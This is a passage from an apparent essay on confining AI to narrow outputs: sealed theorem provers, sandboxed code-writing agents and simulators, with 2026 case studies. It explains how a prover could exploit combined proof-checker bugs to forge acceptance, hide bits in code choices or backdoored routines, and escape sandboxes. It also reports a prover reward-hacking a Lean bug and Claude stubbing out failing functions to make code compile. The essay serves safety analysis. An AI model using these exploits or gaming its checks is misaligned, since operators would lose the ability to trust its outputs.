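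Copied code is a simpler cause of shared faults. The July bug affected both the official kernel and lean4lean, whose author had ported that part from the kernel. A shared language, runtime or number library can have the same effect. *Trust* compares several checkers to overlapping circles, and the user relies on there being no faults in the area common to all of them.

An attacker can still get a false proof past two independent checkers, because the calculation holds only if false proofs turn up at random. The two faults behind the Collatz proof were unrelated. Lean's kernel failed to inspect an expression in a certain position. The old version of Nanoda inspected that position but accepted a particular kind of malformed expression. The proof put an expression of that kind in the position Lean's kernel did not inspect, so both checkers accepted it.

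If faults can be combined like this, the attacker's work adds up instead of multiplying. An AI that needs a month per checker to find a fault needs about two months to fool both, plus the time to make the faults work together. Not every pair will work, but four faults in one checker and five in the other give twenty pairs to try.

The developers still conclude that an independent kernel is worth running, since the attack needed two separate bugs and only worked on an old copy of nanoda. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's author had fixed it, a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) tells users who check possibly malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda. Otherwise, a model that can read bug reports can use them to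 find flaws in the older versions.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

All the kernels in the world can agree on a proof and still leave people with a theorem they did not ask for. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, uses the word misformalisation for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from first-year analysis, that a continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is bounded and includes its edges) has a maximum. The following version adapts it:

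```lean
-- Intended: one point x is at least as good as every other point
theorem has_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := sorry -- proof goes here

-- Wrong: for every y there is some x at least as good, such as y itself
theorem has_max_wrong (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
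```

The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". Swapping them turns a real theorem into a trivial statement with a one-line proof. A checker accepts both, so it gives no warning of an error that makes a statement easier to prove. Leaving out the condition that K is not empty causes less trouble, because it makes the statement false. An empty set has no maximum, and people will notice the mistake when a prover fails on the statement or disproves it.

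This has already happened with an open problem, Erdős Problem 124. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), *Aristotle*, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the error in the statement until the trivial proof appeared. In another Erdős problem, someone had written *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0. It is even easier for an AI to satisfy a question without answering it when the AI can fill in part of the statement. The page for comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, gives the example of a request for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which the solver can satisfy by offering the Riemann hypothesis itself.

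How often a formal statement fails to match the original depends heavily on who writes it and how hard the material is. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports the highest rate. Igorrivin had Aristotle translate and prove 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. It produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements meant what the book did. This is one person's evaluation of one system, which wrote both the statements and the proofs.

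*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests formal statements of competition problems that have a single answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. Provers proved 46% of the machine-translated statements with at least one answer, and 5.4% with two. Roughly one in nine of the proved statements was therefore wrong, and this is a minimum because many wrong statements still allow only one answer. Two AI judges that read the flagged statements without being told about the second answer both called 83% of them unfaithful. They passed 17 as faithful, but changed their verdict on all 17 when told that two answers had been proved.

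Mistakes in the original text make mistranslation more likely. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a tutoring system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One main cause was that the system kept revising its translation until Lean would compile it, which sometimes corrected the student's error.

In the one-bit design, people write the statement themselves, but they make mistakes too. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 misformalisations that its contributors have fixed. They find many of them by periodically running AI provers on the collection and checking any problem the provers solve too easily.

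### A prover that searches its checker for faults

A prover can exploit a fault in the checker without hostile aims if its training rewards whatever the checker accepts, because a trick that passes earns the same reward as a proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had come to use a bug in an old version of Lean's compiler or interface. The paper's audit removed four supposed solutions at one search budget and eight at another. It found no such proofs from two other provers.

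A 1, meaning that the checker accepted the proof, is more likely to result from a fault in the checker when the prover searches more or the theorem is harder. If the statement is false, the prover can get a 1 only through such a fault. If it is true but would take years to prove, exploiting a fault may still be the easiest way. A 1 therefore deserves the most suspicion on the questions for which people most want a sealed superhuman prover.

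The one-bit design also removes the usual ways of noticing that something is wrong. People doubted the Collatz proof because they could examine it, and they found the error in Problem 124 because the proof was trivial. Operators who see only a 1 and destroy the proof would have missed both problems. They could have the checker send a second bit indicating whether the proof was longer than, say, a thousand lines, though an AI can pad a short proof. They could also keep the proof sealed and check it again whenever somebody fixes a kernel. Each new check may reveal another bit, but a change from 1 to 0 would show that the proof had relied on a bug.

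Operators can also submit the opposite of each statement. A consistent logic cannot prove both, so if the checker returns 1 for both, it has a fault. But an AI trying to hide the fault would exploit it for only one of the two. Submitting statements already known to be false has the same weakness, because the AI could avoid exploiting the fault on those. A general model trained on the web will already have seen the source code of public checkers, so operators could make it harder for the AI to prepare by writing a checker privately and running it only after the proof is final.

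Selsam's version of the September memory fault ended in a proof of False, but faults that corrupt a program's memory sometimes let an attacker take control of the program. The checker is the only part of the box that both reads the AI's output and sends something outside, so an AI that controlled it could do more than forge a 1. A very plain checker for set theory, without fast arithmetic or nested data types, would offer fewer places to attack. However, its proofs would be much longer, and someone would have to translate the libraries that modern provers depend on.

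## What machine-checked mathematics is worth to other research

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob calls the one-bit prover useless. When Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how the answer would save the world. He grants that a prover could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but says his own field, the theory of safe AI, would gain only "a week or a month" because its researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems rather than proving them. He says they have hardly ever had an exact statement without knowing whether it was provable, and then only for about a week at a time.

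AI systems have since done much of what Alice proposed. In November 2026, a mathematician working with one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which provides some evidence on Bob's question.

### The results of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked the open problems of mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The AI results behind this wave came about in quite different ways.

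| Result | How people and AI found it | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Erdős problems (May) | An agent used language models to propose strategies | Lean, at every step |
| Navier–Stokes blowup under an outside force (September) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours | A computer-checked proof |
| 372 open problems, some only in part (October) | An internal OpenAI model, usually one agent with one prompt | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
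| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture (November) | A start-up's research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model | A complete Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | An Anthropic mathematician worked with Claude for months | A Lean proof that several kernels accepted |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believed OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so it is unclear how much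 of the approach began with the agents. In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a stronger result that needs no outside force.

OpenAI's October release was much broader and much cheaper per result. Almost all of it came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports an average of three hours of computing per result, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the real cost per result was about eleven times higher.

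The company counts about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved, which is 6% of all the problems it tried. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof, so a bounded prover would have returned a 0 for them.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials, but it matters because of its implications for quantum computing. If a quantum computer reads its input *T* times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture is that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably over random inputs, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. If this is true, an ordinary computer could read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue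 until the unread bits barely affect the answer. On most inputs, it would need only polynomially more reads than the quantum computer.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof on its own machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, was pleased but modest about its consequences. The theorem rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts already thought impossible. Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that it does not change how anyone builds quantum computers.

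Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. That is about ten times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, which had just over 1.6 million lines in April (Miranda, 2026, *Asking the Right Question*). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no paper accompanied the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several kernels had accepted an exported copy of the proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so there was little of the usual worry that the theorem had been mistranslated.

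*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a real setting that resembled the simplified one. In Alpöge's account, Claude then went far ahead and made dozens of astonishing suggestions. The announcement's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks later.

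### General models with checked output

Most of these results came from general language models whose output happened to be narrow. They show how much people can get from machine-checkable output, but not that a narrow model would have been enough. The systems also were not sealed provers, since Alpöge could steer Claude whenever an approach looked promising and mathematicians can read every proof.

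The documented system closest to a bounded prover is the agent that solved the nine Erdős problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes how it proposes a strategy and submits each step to Lean, which rejects mistakes even when the agent is confident in them. Yet it too relies on language models for its ideas. Nine problems is also few compared with later results that year, but the later models were stronger, so the agent's tighter design may have little to do with the difference.

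There is some reason to hope that a narrower model could do more. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A model could learn all of that mathematics without knowing anything about people. But nobody has shown that a model trained only on mathematics would learn to use it as well as a broader model does.

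### What a bare "yes" would have been worth

The Riemann hypothesis suits a one-bit prover unusually well because people had agreed on its exact statement long before anyone could prove it. Alice's machine could have returned a 1 and destroyed all 17 million lines. How much would mathematicians then have gained?

Mathematicians would have learned very little from a "yes" about whether the hypothesis is true. An expert who was already 95% confident would have gained about 0.07 bits of information. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that hundreds of papers and books had already explored what follows from the hypothesis. The main immediate effect of a "yes" would have been to make their conditional theorems unconditional.

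A new proof can have little effect on practice, as primality testing shows. Alpöge's proof extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies that a standard test never errs if it tries every base up to about 2(ln *n*)². For a 300-digit number, that means roughly 950,000 bases. Programmers already use a version that tries 50 random bases and wrongly accepts a composite number less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. The guarantee is new, but nobody would give up the faster test for it. Leech and colleagues make the same point about a weaker theorem on the zeta function from the October release.

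A yes-or-no answer from a prover is more useful when the experts are wrong. Computer scientists write ω for the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best possible methods multiply two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^ω steps when *n* is very large. The method taught in schools gives an exponent of 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the bound to about 2.81. Many researchers were sure that ω was 2. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. A prover that returned only one bit could have shown those researchers that there was no point looking for anything faster than *n*^2.25, provided that somebody had thought to ask about 9/4.

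Even so, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly in signal processing. It reduces the number of steps from *n* log *n* to *n* times log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999, or thereabouts. On a billion data points the saving comes to less than one step in a billion, before counting any overheads. Mathematics often takes a long time to become useful, and Aaronson expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find practical uses for some of them. (Cryptography is quicker, since a weakness in a cipher matters as soon as somebody finds it.)

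That hope depends on having the proofs, which the one-bit design destroys. October's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems, builds a strange new kind of code. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help but thought people had a lot to learn from it. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. To find out, they will need much more than one bit of output from the system.

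### Choosing what to prove

Bob's objection would apply even if everyone could read the prover's proofs, because somebody still has to choose the theorem. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent another problem, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. Tao worries that AI is using up the fruitful problems faster than people can find new ones. If he is right, a better prover makes the choice of question more important.

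This also makes counts of solved problems a poor guide to value. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tries using lists of problems that people drew up in advance, including the Millennium problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, and calls the measure crude. AI is clearly producing more mathematics, but the value of the additions is hard to quantify. For the October release, OpenAI could also try 4,000 problems and publish whatever worked, whereas a safety researcher who needs one particular theorem cannot substitute another.

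Miranda is optimistic about dividing the work, with machines checking the answer and people checking the question. A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so this leaves people far less to read. Miranda even expects that most of what people care about, including love, could be written in mathematical form. The difficulty for AI safety is that someone has to do the writing. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a neural network *f* never gives a harmful answer:

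for every input *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is not in *H*.

The network is already exactly defined, because it is a list of numbers and a rule for combining them. *X* is the set of inputs that the guarantee should cover, and *H* is the set of harmful answers. For a network that reads road signs, *X* could be every image that differs from a given photograph by less than some fixed amount, and *H* could be every label except the right one. For a system that gives medical or political advice, nobody knows how to define *H*, because whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A theorem about a convenient substitute for *H* would leave out the cases that people had failed to foresee, which are the ones they most need it to cover.

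A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post about academics leaving for AI companies, argues that many questions in the theory of safe AI are either ill-defined or too hard. The field has long included proofs about arbitrary programs, but programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove little about them in general. Other questions concern an agent that reasons about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Deciding what properties such reasoning should have takes philosophical work, and until that is done there is nothing to prove. A working mathematician in the discussion agreed.

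Another participant had just opened a public collection of safety problems for mathematicians. Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of them, organised into eight research agendas. This may be the quickest way to get mathematicians started, but it also gives the models part of the choice that Bob wanted people to keep because he feared a hidden trap. Today's models may well set no traps, but anyone who takes the problems from one general model and the proofs from another is relying on much more than a proof checker.

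A prover could also help people work out their definitions, which requires only short answers. For example, a researcher might propose a definition of an agent that never resists being switched off. The prover can look for a proof that every agent meeting the definition is useless, perhaps because it never does better than an agent that does nothing. If it finds one, the researcher can drop the definition that afternoon instead of after a year of building on it. Bob's estimate assumes that researchers think up theorems first and prove them afterwards. Where they go back and forth between the two, a prover would save more than a month. How much more depends on how close the subject is to mathematics. Explaining how a neural network divides computation among its internal circuits looks fairly close, while deciding what would count as good values is far from it.

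### Whether theory helps safety more than capabilities

In 2026, some safety researchers went further and argued that making mathematics easier to do would help make AI safe more than it would help make it capable. Developers mostly make AI systems more capable by adding computing power, finding better data and adjusting methods that already work. The mathematics they need is largely undergraduate algebra and calculus. They can try many changes and keep the few that help without knowing why they work. But a safeguard against irreversible harm has to work the first time, so its designers need to understand beforehand why it should work.

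A related argument was that AI seemed to be improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, so there could be a period when people were able to check the behaviour of models faster than developers made new ones. In May this argument depended on a forecast that AI would be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027. By December, earlier than forecast, djbinder was describing frontier systems as already superhuman at solving open problems. But the argument also depends on people who can turn questions about models into exact statements, and there are few of them.

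Critics pointed to the history of deep learning, where theory has contributed little in two decades. One exception is muP, a method for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as a network grows, so that values tuned on a small network still work on a large one. This history supports the claim that capabilities can advance without theory. It is much less encouraging about safety, because theorists have not explained neural networks well enough either to improve them or to guarantee their behaviour. Some supporters reply that existing mathematics is probably rich enough and that the hard part is finding simplified models that still behave like real networks, which would again be a problem of choosing what to prove.

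A good theory of learning would also help both sides. If mathematicians could show which features of training lead a network to generalise well, developers could design training methods to produce those features. Developers could also use tools that reveal how a model performs some operation to find out which operation it lacks. But even a theorem about the central operation of deep learning can leave capabilities unchanged, at least for a while. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, and October's release contained a method for it that attains the exponent 9/4, but the method has had no known effect on the cost of training.

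Besides the theorems, the laboratories gained training methods that may be useful elsewhere. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams thinks the skill may not carry over much beyond mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, training a general model to prove theorems may advance AI capabilities more than all its theorems improve safety. Keeping the model behind a proof checker would not prevent this, because its developers could reuse the training method elsewhere.

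None of the celebrated proofs of 2026 is about the safety of an AI system, and no AI-proved theorem has visibly changed how developers train or contain their models. The guarantee behind the verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, is the closest thing in that record to a working safety theorem. It helped people accept 17 million lines from a general model within a day, before anyone understood the argument. The guarantee was possible because people can state exactly what a proof checker must do.

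## Software written inside a sandbox

Few programs have a job that people can state as exactly as a proof checker's. A sandboxed programmer has to work from whatever description people can give it, in four steps:

1. People copy a specification into the sandbox, along with any files the job needs, such as existing code, test data and a compiler.
2. The AI writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, with no network connection.
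3. The AI submits a finished program, and the operators put it through a gate, which may be a set of tests, a proof, human review or some combination.
4. If the program passes, the operators take out the code and delete everything else.

The sandbox confines the AI's direct effects while it works, but it does much less about the code that comes out.

### A wider channel than a prover's

A one-bit prover that succeeds can return only a 1, but an AI that writes software can choose among countless programs that meet the specification. It can write "a < b" or "b > a" without changing what the program does, so it could use that choice to encode one bit. A million lines of code with one such choice every ten lines could carry 100,000 bits, enough for about 2,000 words of English. Software that rewrites code into a standard form would remove many of these choices, but not the larger ones, such as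 which method to use. Operators could ask for the shortest program that meets the specification, which would leave the AI very little choice, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

Unlike a proof, which can affect the world only through the people who read it, a program also acts on any computer where somebody runs it, with whatever access they give it. It can therefore harm people who have never read its code.

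Operators can limit that access for some programs. A sorting routine doesn't need files or a network, so its users can run it without them. In research, people often want a program's result more than the program itself. A program that analyzes experimental data can stay in the sandbox and send out only a few numbers, which makes the channel nearly as narrow as a prover's. This doesn't work for software whose purpose is to handle files and connections.

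### Three gates and a sorting routine

Suppose the job is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. The following routine meets it, and Lean accepts the proof:

```lean
-- A "sorting" routine that throws its input away
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

-- Specification: the output is in ascending order
theorem mySort_ascending (xs : List Nat) :
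    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil

-- Forgotten: the output must be a rearrangement of the input
-- (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

An empty list has no items out of order, so the proof is valid even though the routine is useless. If the specification also requires the input and output to contain the same numbers, a routine can still drop repeats and turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If it also requires the lengths to match, a routine can still turn [3, 1, 1] into [1, 3, 3]. The specification has to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, which leaves exactly one correct output for each list of numbers.

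Even this specification leaves things out. The table shows how four bad routines would fare.

| Routine | A few ordinary tests | Proof that the output is ascending | Proof that it is also a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Sorts correctly, but returns an empty list if the input starts with one secret number | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Tries every rearrangement until one is in order | Passes if the lists are short | Passes | Passes |
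| Sorts correctly and sends a copy of the list to somebody else | Passes | Passes, unless the specification covers the program's actions | Passes, unless the specification covers the program's actions |

Tests cover only the cases somebody chose. If the secret number in the second routine has 64 bits, random testing at a billion lists a second would take about 585 years on average to find it. An AI that can see the tests can pass them even more easily, by writing a program that handles only those cases.

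A proof covers every possible input, including the secret number, but only for the properties in the specification. It would not rule out the slow routine, which could take decades to sort 20 numbers, unless the specification limited the running time.

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to specify, and anyone who reads the four routines will probably object to all of them. But people read slowly. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which is no longer true when an AI writes the code. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 63 forty-hour weeks to review a million lines. Microsoft's .NET team, which insists on taking full responsibility for everything it ships, merged 535 of the 878 changes a coding agent proposed over ten months. The merged changes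 added about 95,000 lines, which some teams of agents can now write in a morning.

### Code that comes with a proof

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification. They gave nine general models thousands of specifications in three languages. For most tasks, each model had five attempts. After each failure, the model received the checker's error messages and could change both the program and the proof.

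| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The higher figures are the fairer measure for an operator who can afford to run nine models. The checker rejects every failed attempt, so running all nine and keeping whichever answer passes does not reduce safety.

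Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while a Lean user has to supply more of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' training data showed Lean used mainly for mathematics. However, Dafny's success rate has to be weighed against the amount of software its users must trust, which is much larger than Lean's small kernel, as Lean's developers pointed out in a June 2026 talk. Lean's developers have an interest in the comparison, but it matters when a sandboxed AI might look for faults in the checker.

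The models usually wrote a plausible program easily but got stuck on the proof. They failed more often as the solutions grew longer, and most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. The researchers also had to block ways of cheating, such as using a command to turn off the checker or changing the specification so that it requires nothing.

When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of the successes, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations from another language. The models gave trivial answers to some of the weak specifications, just as a model could answer the sorting specification with an empty list. Under the rules of the task, these answers count as successes.

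Current models can probably do much better than the 2025 rates, which come from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easier task of adding missing proof steps to existing Dafny programs, the best single model's score had risen from 68% to 89% in little more than a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark as its main broad test, but larger projects better show what changed in 2026.

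Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. According to Lean's developers, Sergey finished 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days with help from Claude, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. If the estimate is right, AI made the work four or five times faster. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

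### The lean-zip case

Ten AI agents went further and built a whole program with its proof. They produced lean-zip, a version in Lean of the widely used compression library zlib. Its main theorem says that, for any data *x* smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*.

This equation is an incomplete specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it while compressing nothing. It also does not specify what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor did not make, which is what an attacker would send. Other proofs in lean-zip cover parts of the compression format, and the program passed zlib's own tests, so the agents had not exploited the incomplete specification.

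*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and asked Claude to attack what was left. Claude mainly used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program about 105 million times in 19 hours. They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but Claude found two bugs.

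One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, which the agents had not proved anything about. The header of a 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again from zero, so a request for that many bytes made the runtime reserve 23. The program could then write far past the end of the reserved space. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026. The theorem about compression could not have revealed it, because every Lean proof about a program assumes that the runtime works.

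Both faults were outside what the agents had proved. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* compares this with a 2011 test of CompCert, a partly verified compiler. The test found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. The proofs are only part of the reason for the clean result in the rest of lean-zip, because Lean prevents most memory faults even in code without proofs. The unproved archive reader had no memory faults of its own either. Fuzzers that look for crashes also do little to test whether decompression returns the right data, which is what the theorem guarantees.

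The operators of a sandboxed programmer therefore need a list of what the proof does not cover. The archive reader was a small part of lean-zip, but it was the first part to handle an untrusted file.

### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

The largest programs that AI wrote in 2026 went through tests and review instead of proofs. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Its developers kept having to fix memory faults. In May, Jarred Sumner had Claude translate all of it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such faults. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from a favorable account.

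Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Each piece of code had one copy as its author and at least two others as reviewers, who saw only the change and had to assume it was wrong. The reviewers caught many errors, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Separate reviewers are useful against honest mistakes, but much less so against a model with hidden aims, because the reviewers are copies of the same model and may share those aims.

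Claude also found a workaround similar to the empty list. When told to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds.

The main test before Sumner merged the port was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The port passed all of it on six platforms, but people still found 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did). In one, a line of Zig updated some data inside a check that always runs. The matching Rust check is left out of the version that users receive, so the update was left out too. The code looked the same in both languages and worked in the developers' own builds.

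The team has since fixed all 19, but the work after writing the code has been slower. Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that on 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, Bun still had no numbered release in Rust. Over 18 days, the number of open changes from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475, which suggests the AI was proposing changes much faster than anyone was dealing with them.

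GitHub's rewrite was slower and more gradual. Its Copilot runtime manages the sessions, tools and model calls of the company's coding agents. Stephen Toub and a set of AI agents replaced it with more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about fourteen and a half weeks, for roughly $120,000. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed "a year or two". The work arrived in 128 batches averaging over 6,000 lines each, and the old end-to-end tests ran throughout. Teammates reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all of it.

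In both projects, the old program served as a nearly complete specification, since the right output for any input was whatever the old program produced. The same would be true for a scientist moving an old climate model to a modern language. Most research software lacks this advantage. When scientists write the first program to test a new idea, they have nothing to compare it with and may mistake a wrong answer for a discovery.

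AI can also write large programs without an original to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how three engineers used the company's coding agent to build a product of about a million lines in five months, starting from an empty repository. That is still very fast, but people had to decide what the product should do as they went.

### Would a sealed sandbox have allowed either?

Sumner's agents ran on a rented cloud machine rather than in a sandbox. They pushed their changes to a shared repository and got their lists of failures from external build machines. Some of Bun's tests open every available network connection or start about 10,000 processes. Asking Claude to be careful did not protect the machine, which Sumner writes needed stronger isolation. Limits on memory and processor use helped, but the machine still crashed several times.

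The Bun port could have run in a sealed sandbox with more preparation. The original code, the compiler and the tests all existed at the start, so Sumner could have copied them in together with any packages they needed. Supporting six platforms would have required Windows and Apple machines inside the boundary, and so much more hardware than a prover's single server. The model would also have had to run inside, or send its commands through a tightly restricted link. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions. The port would probably have failed without this supervision, but every log an operator reads carries another message from the AI out of the sandbox.

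GitHub's project would have been more awkward to run in a sandbox. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company kept shipping releases during the work, and that Toub's colleagues kept adding features to the program the agents were replacing. Operators would have had to carry those changes into the sandbox and put each of the 128 batches through a gate on the way out. The runtime connects models with tools, so its tests would have needed imitations of both. The agents could still have written the code, but as a series of separate sealed jobs, with less information about how each batch performed in use.

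Sealing the sandbox would not have changed where the code was used afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) concludes that this version now runs on millions of devices. Bun is designed to open files and network connections, so it can do both on those devices. GitHub's runtime controls how AI agents reach their tools. An AI programmer with hidden aims would have little need to escape its sandbox if its operators were going to install its code in places like these.

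### Whether sandboxes hold

A sandbox is usually software too, so it can have faults like the one Claude found in Lean's runtime. It also restricts only what someone thought to limit. For example, the machine that ran Bun's tests ran out of disk space even after Sumner had capped its memory and processor use.

Running many agents increases the risk that at least one escapes its sandbox. If 64 agents each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, there would be a 47% chance that at least one escaped.

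Operators can remove the network hardware, which is harder to get wrong than a software setting, but somebody then has to carry in every package and update by hand.

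## Simulators and prediction models without actuators

A simulator or prediction model takes a description of a situation and returns what is likely to follow from it. The input may describe a protein's sequence, the current state of the atmosphere or a crystal that nobody has made yet. People read the prediction and decide what to do, so the system needs no network connection and nobody has to run its output as code.

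Many of these systems are narrow models, with little ability outside their own field. This matters because their outputs can carry a lot of information. A predicted structure for a protein of 300 amino acids gives positions for about 2,400 non-hydrogen atoms. With three coordinates per atom and about 17 bits per coordinate, that is over 120,000 bits, about 50% more than a proof of 10,000 characters.

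### Known equations and learned models

If scientists know the equations that govern a system, they can compute its future in small steps. Let *s* be the state of the system and *F*(*s*) the rate of change that the equations give. Then

*s*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ *s*(*t*) + Δ*t* × *F*(*s*(*t*)).

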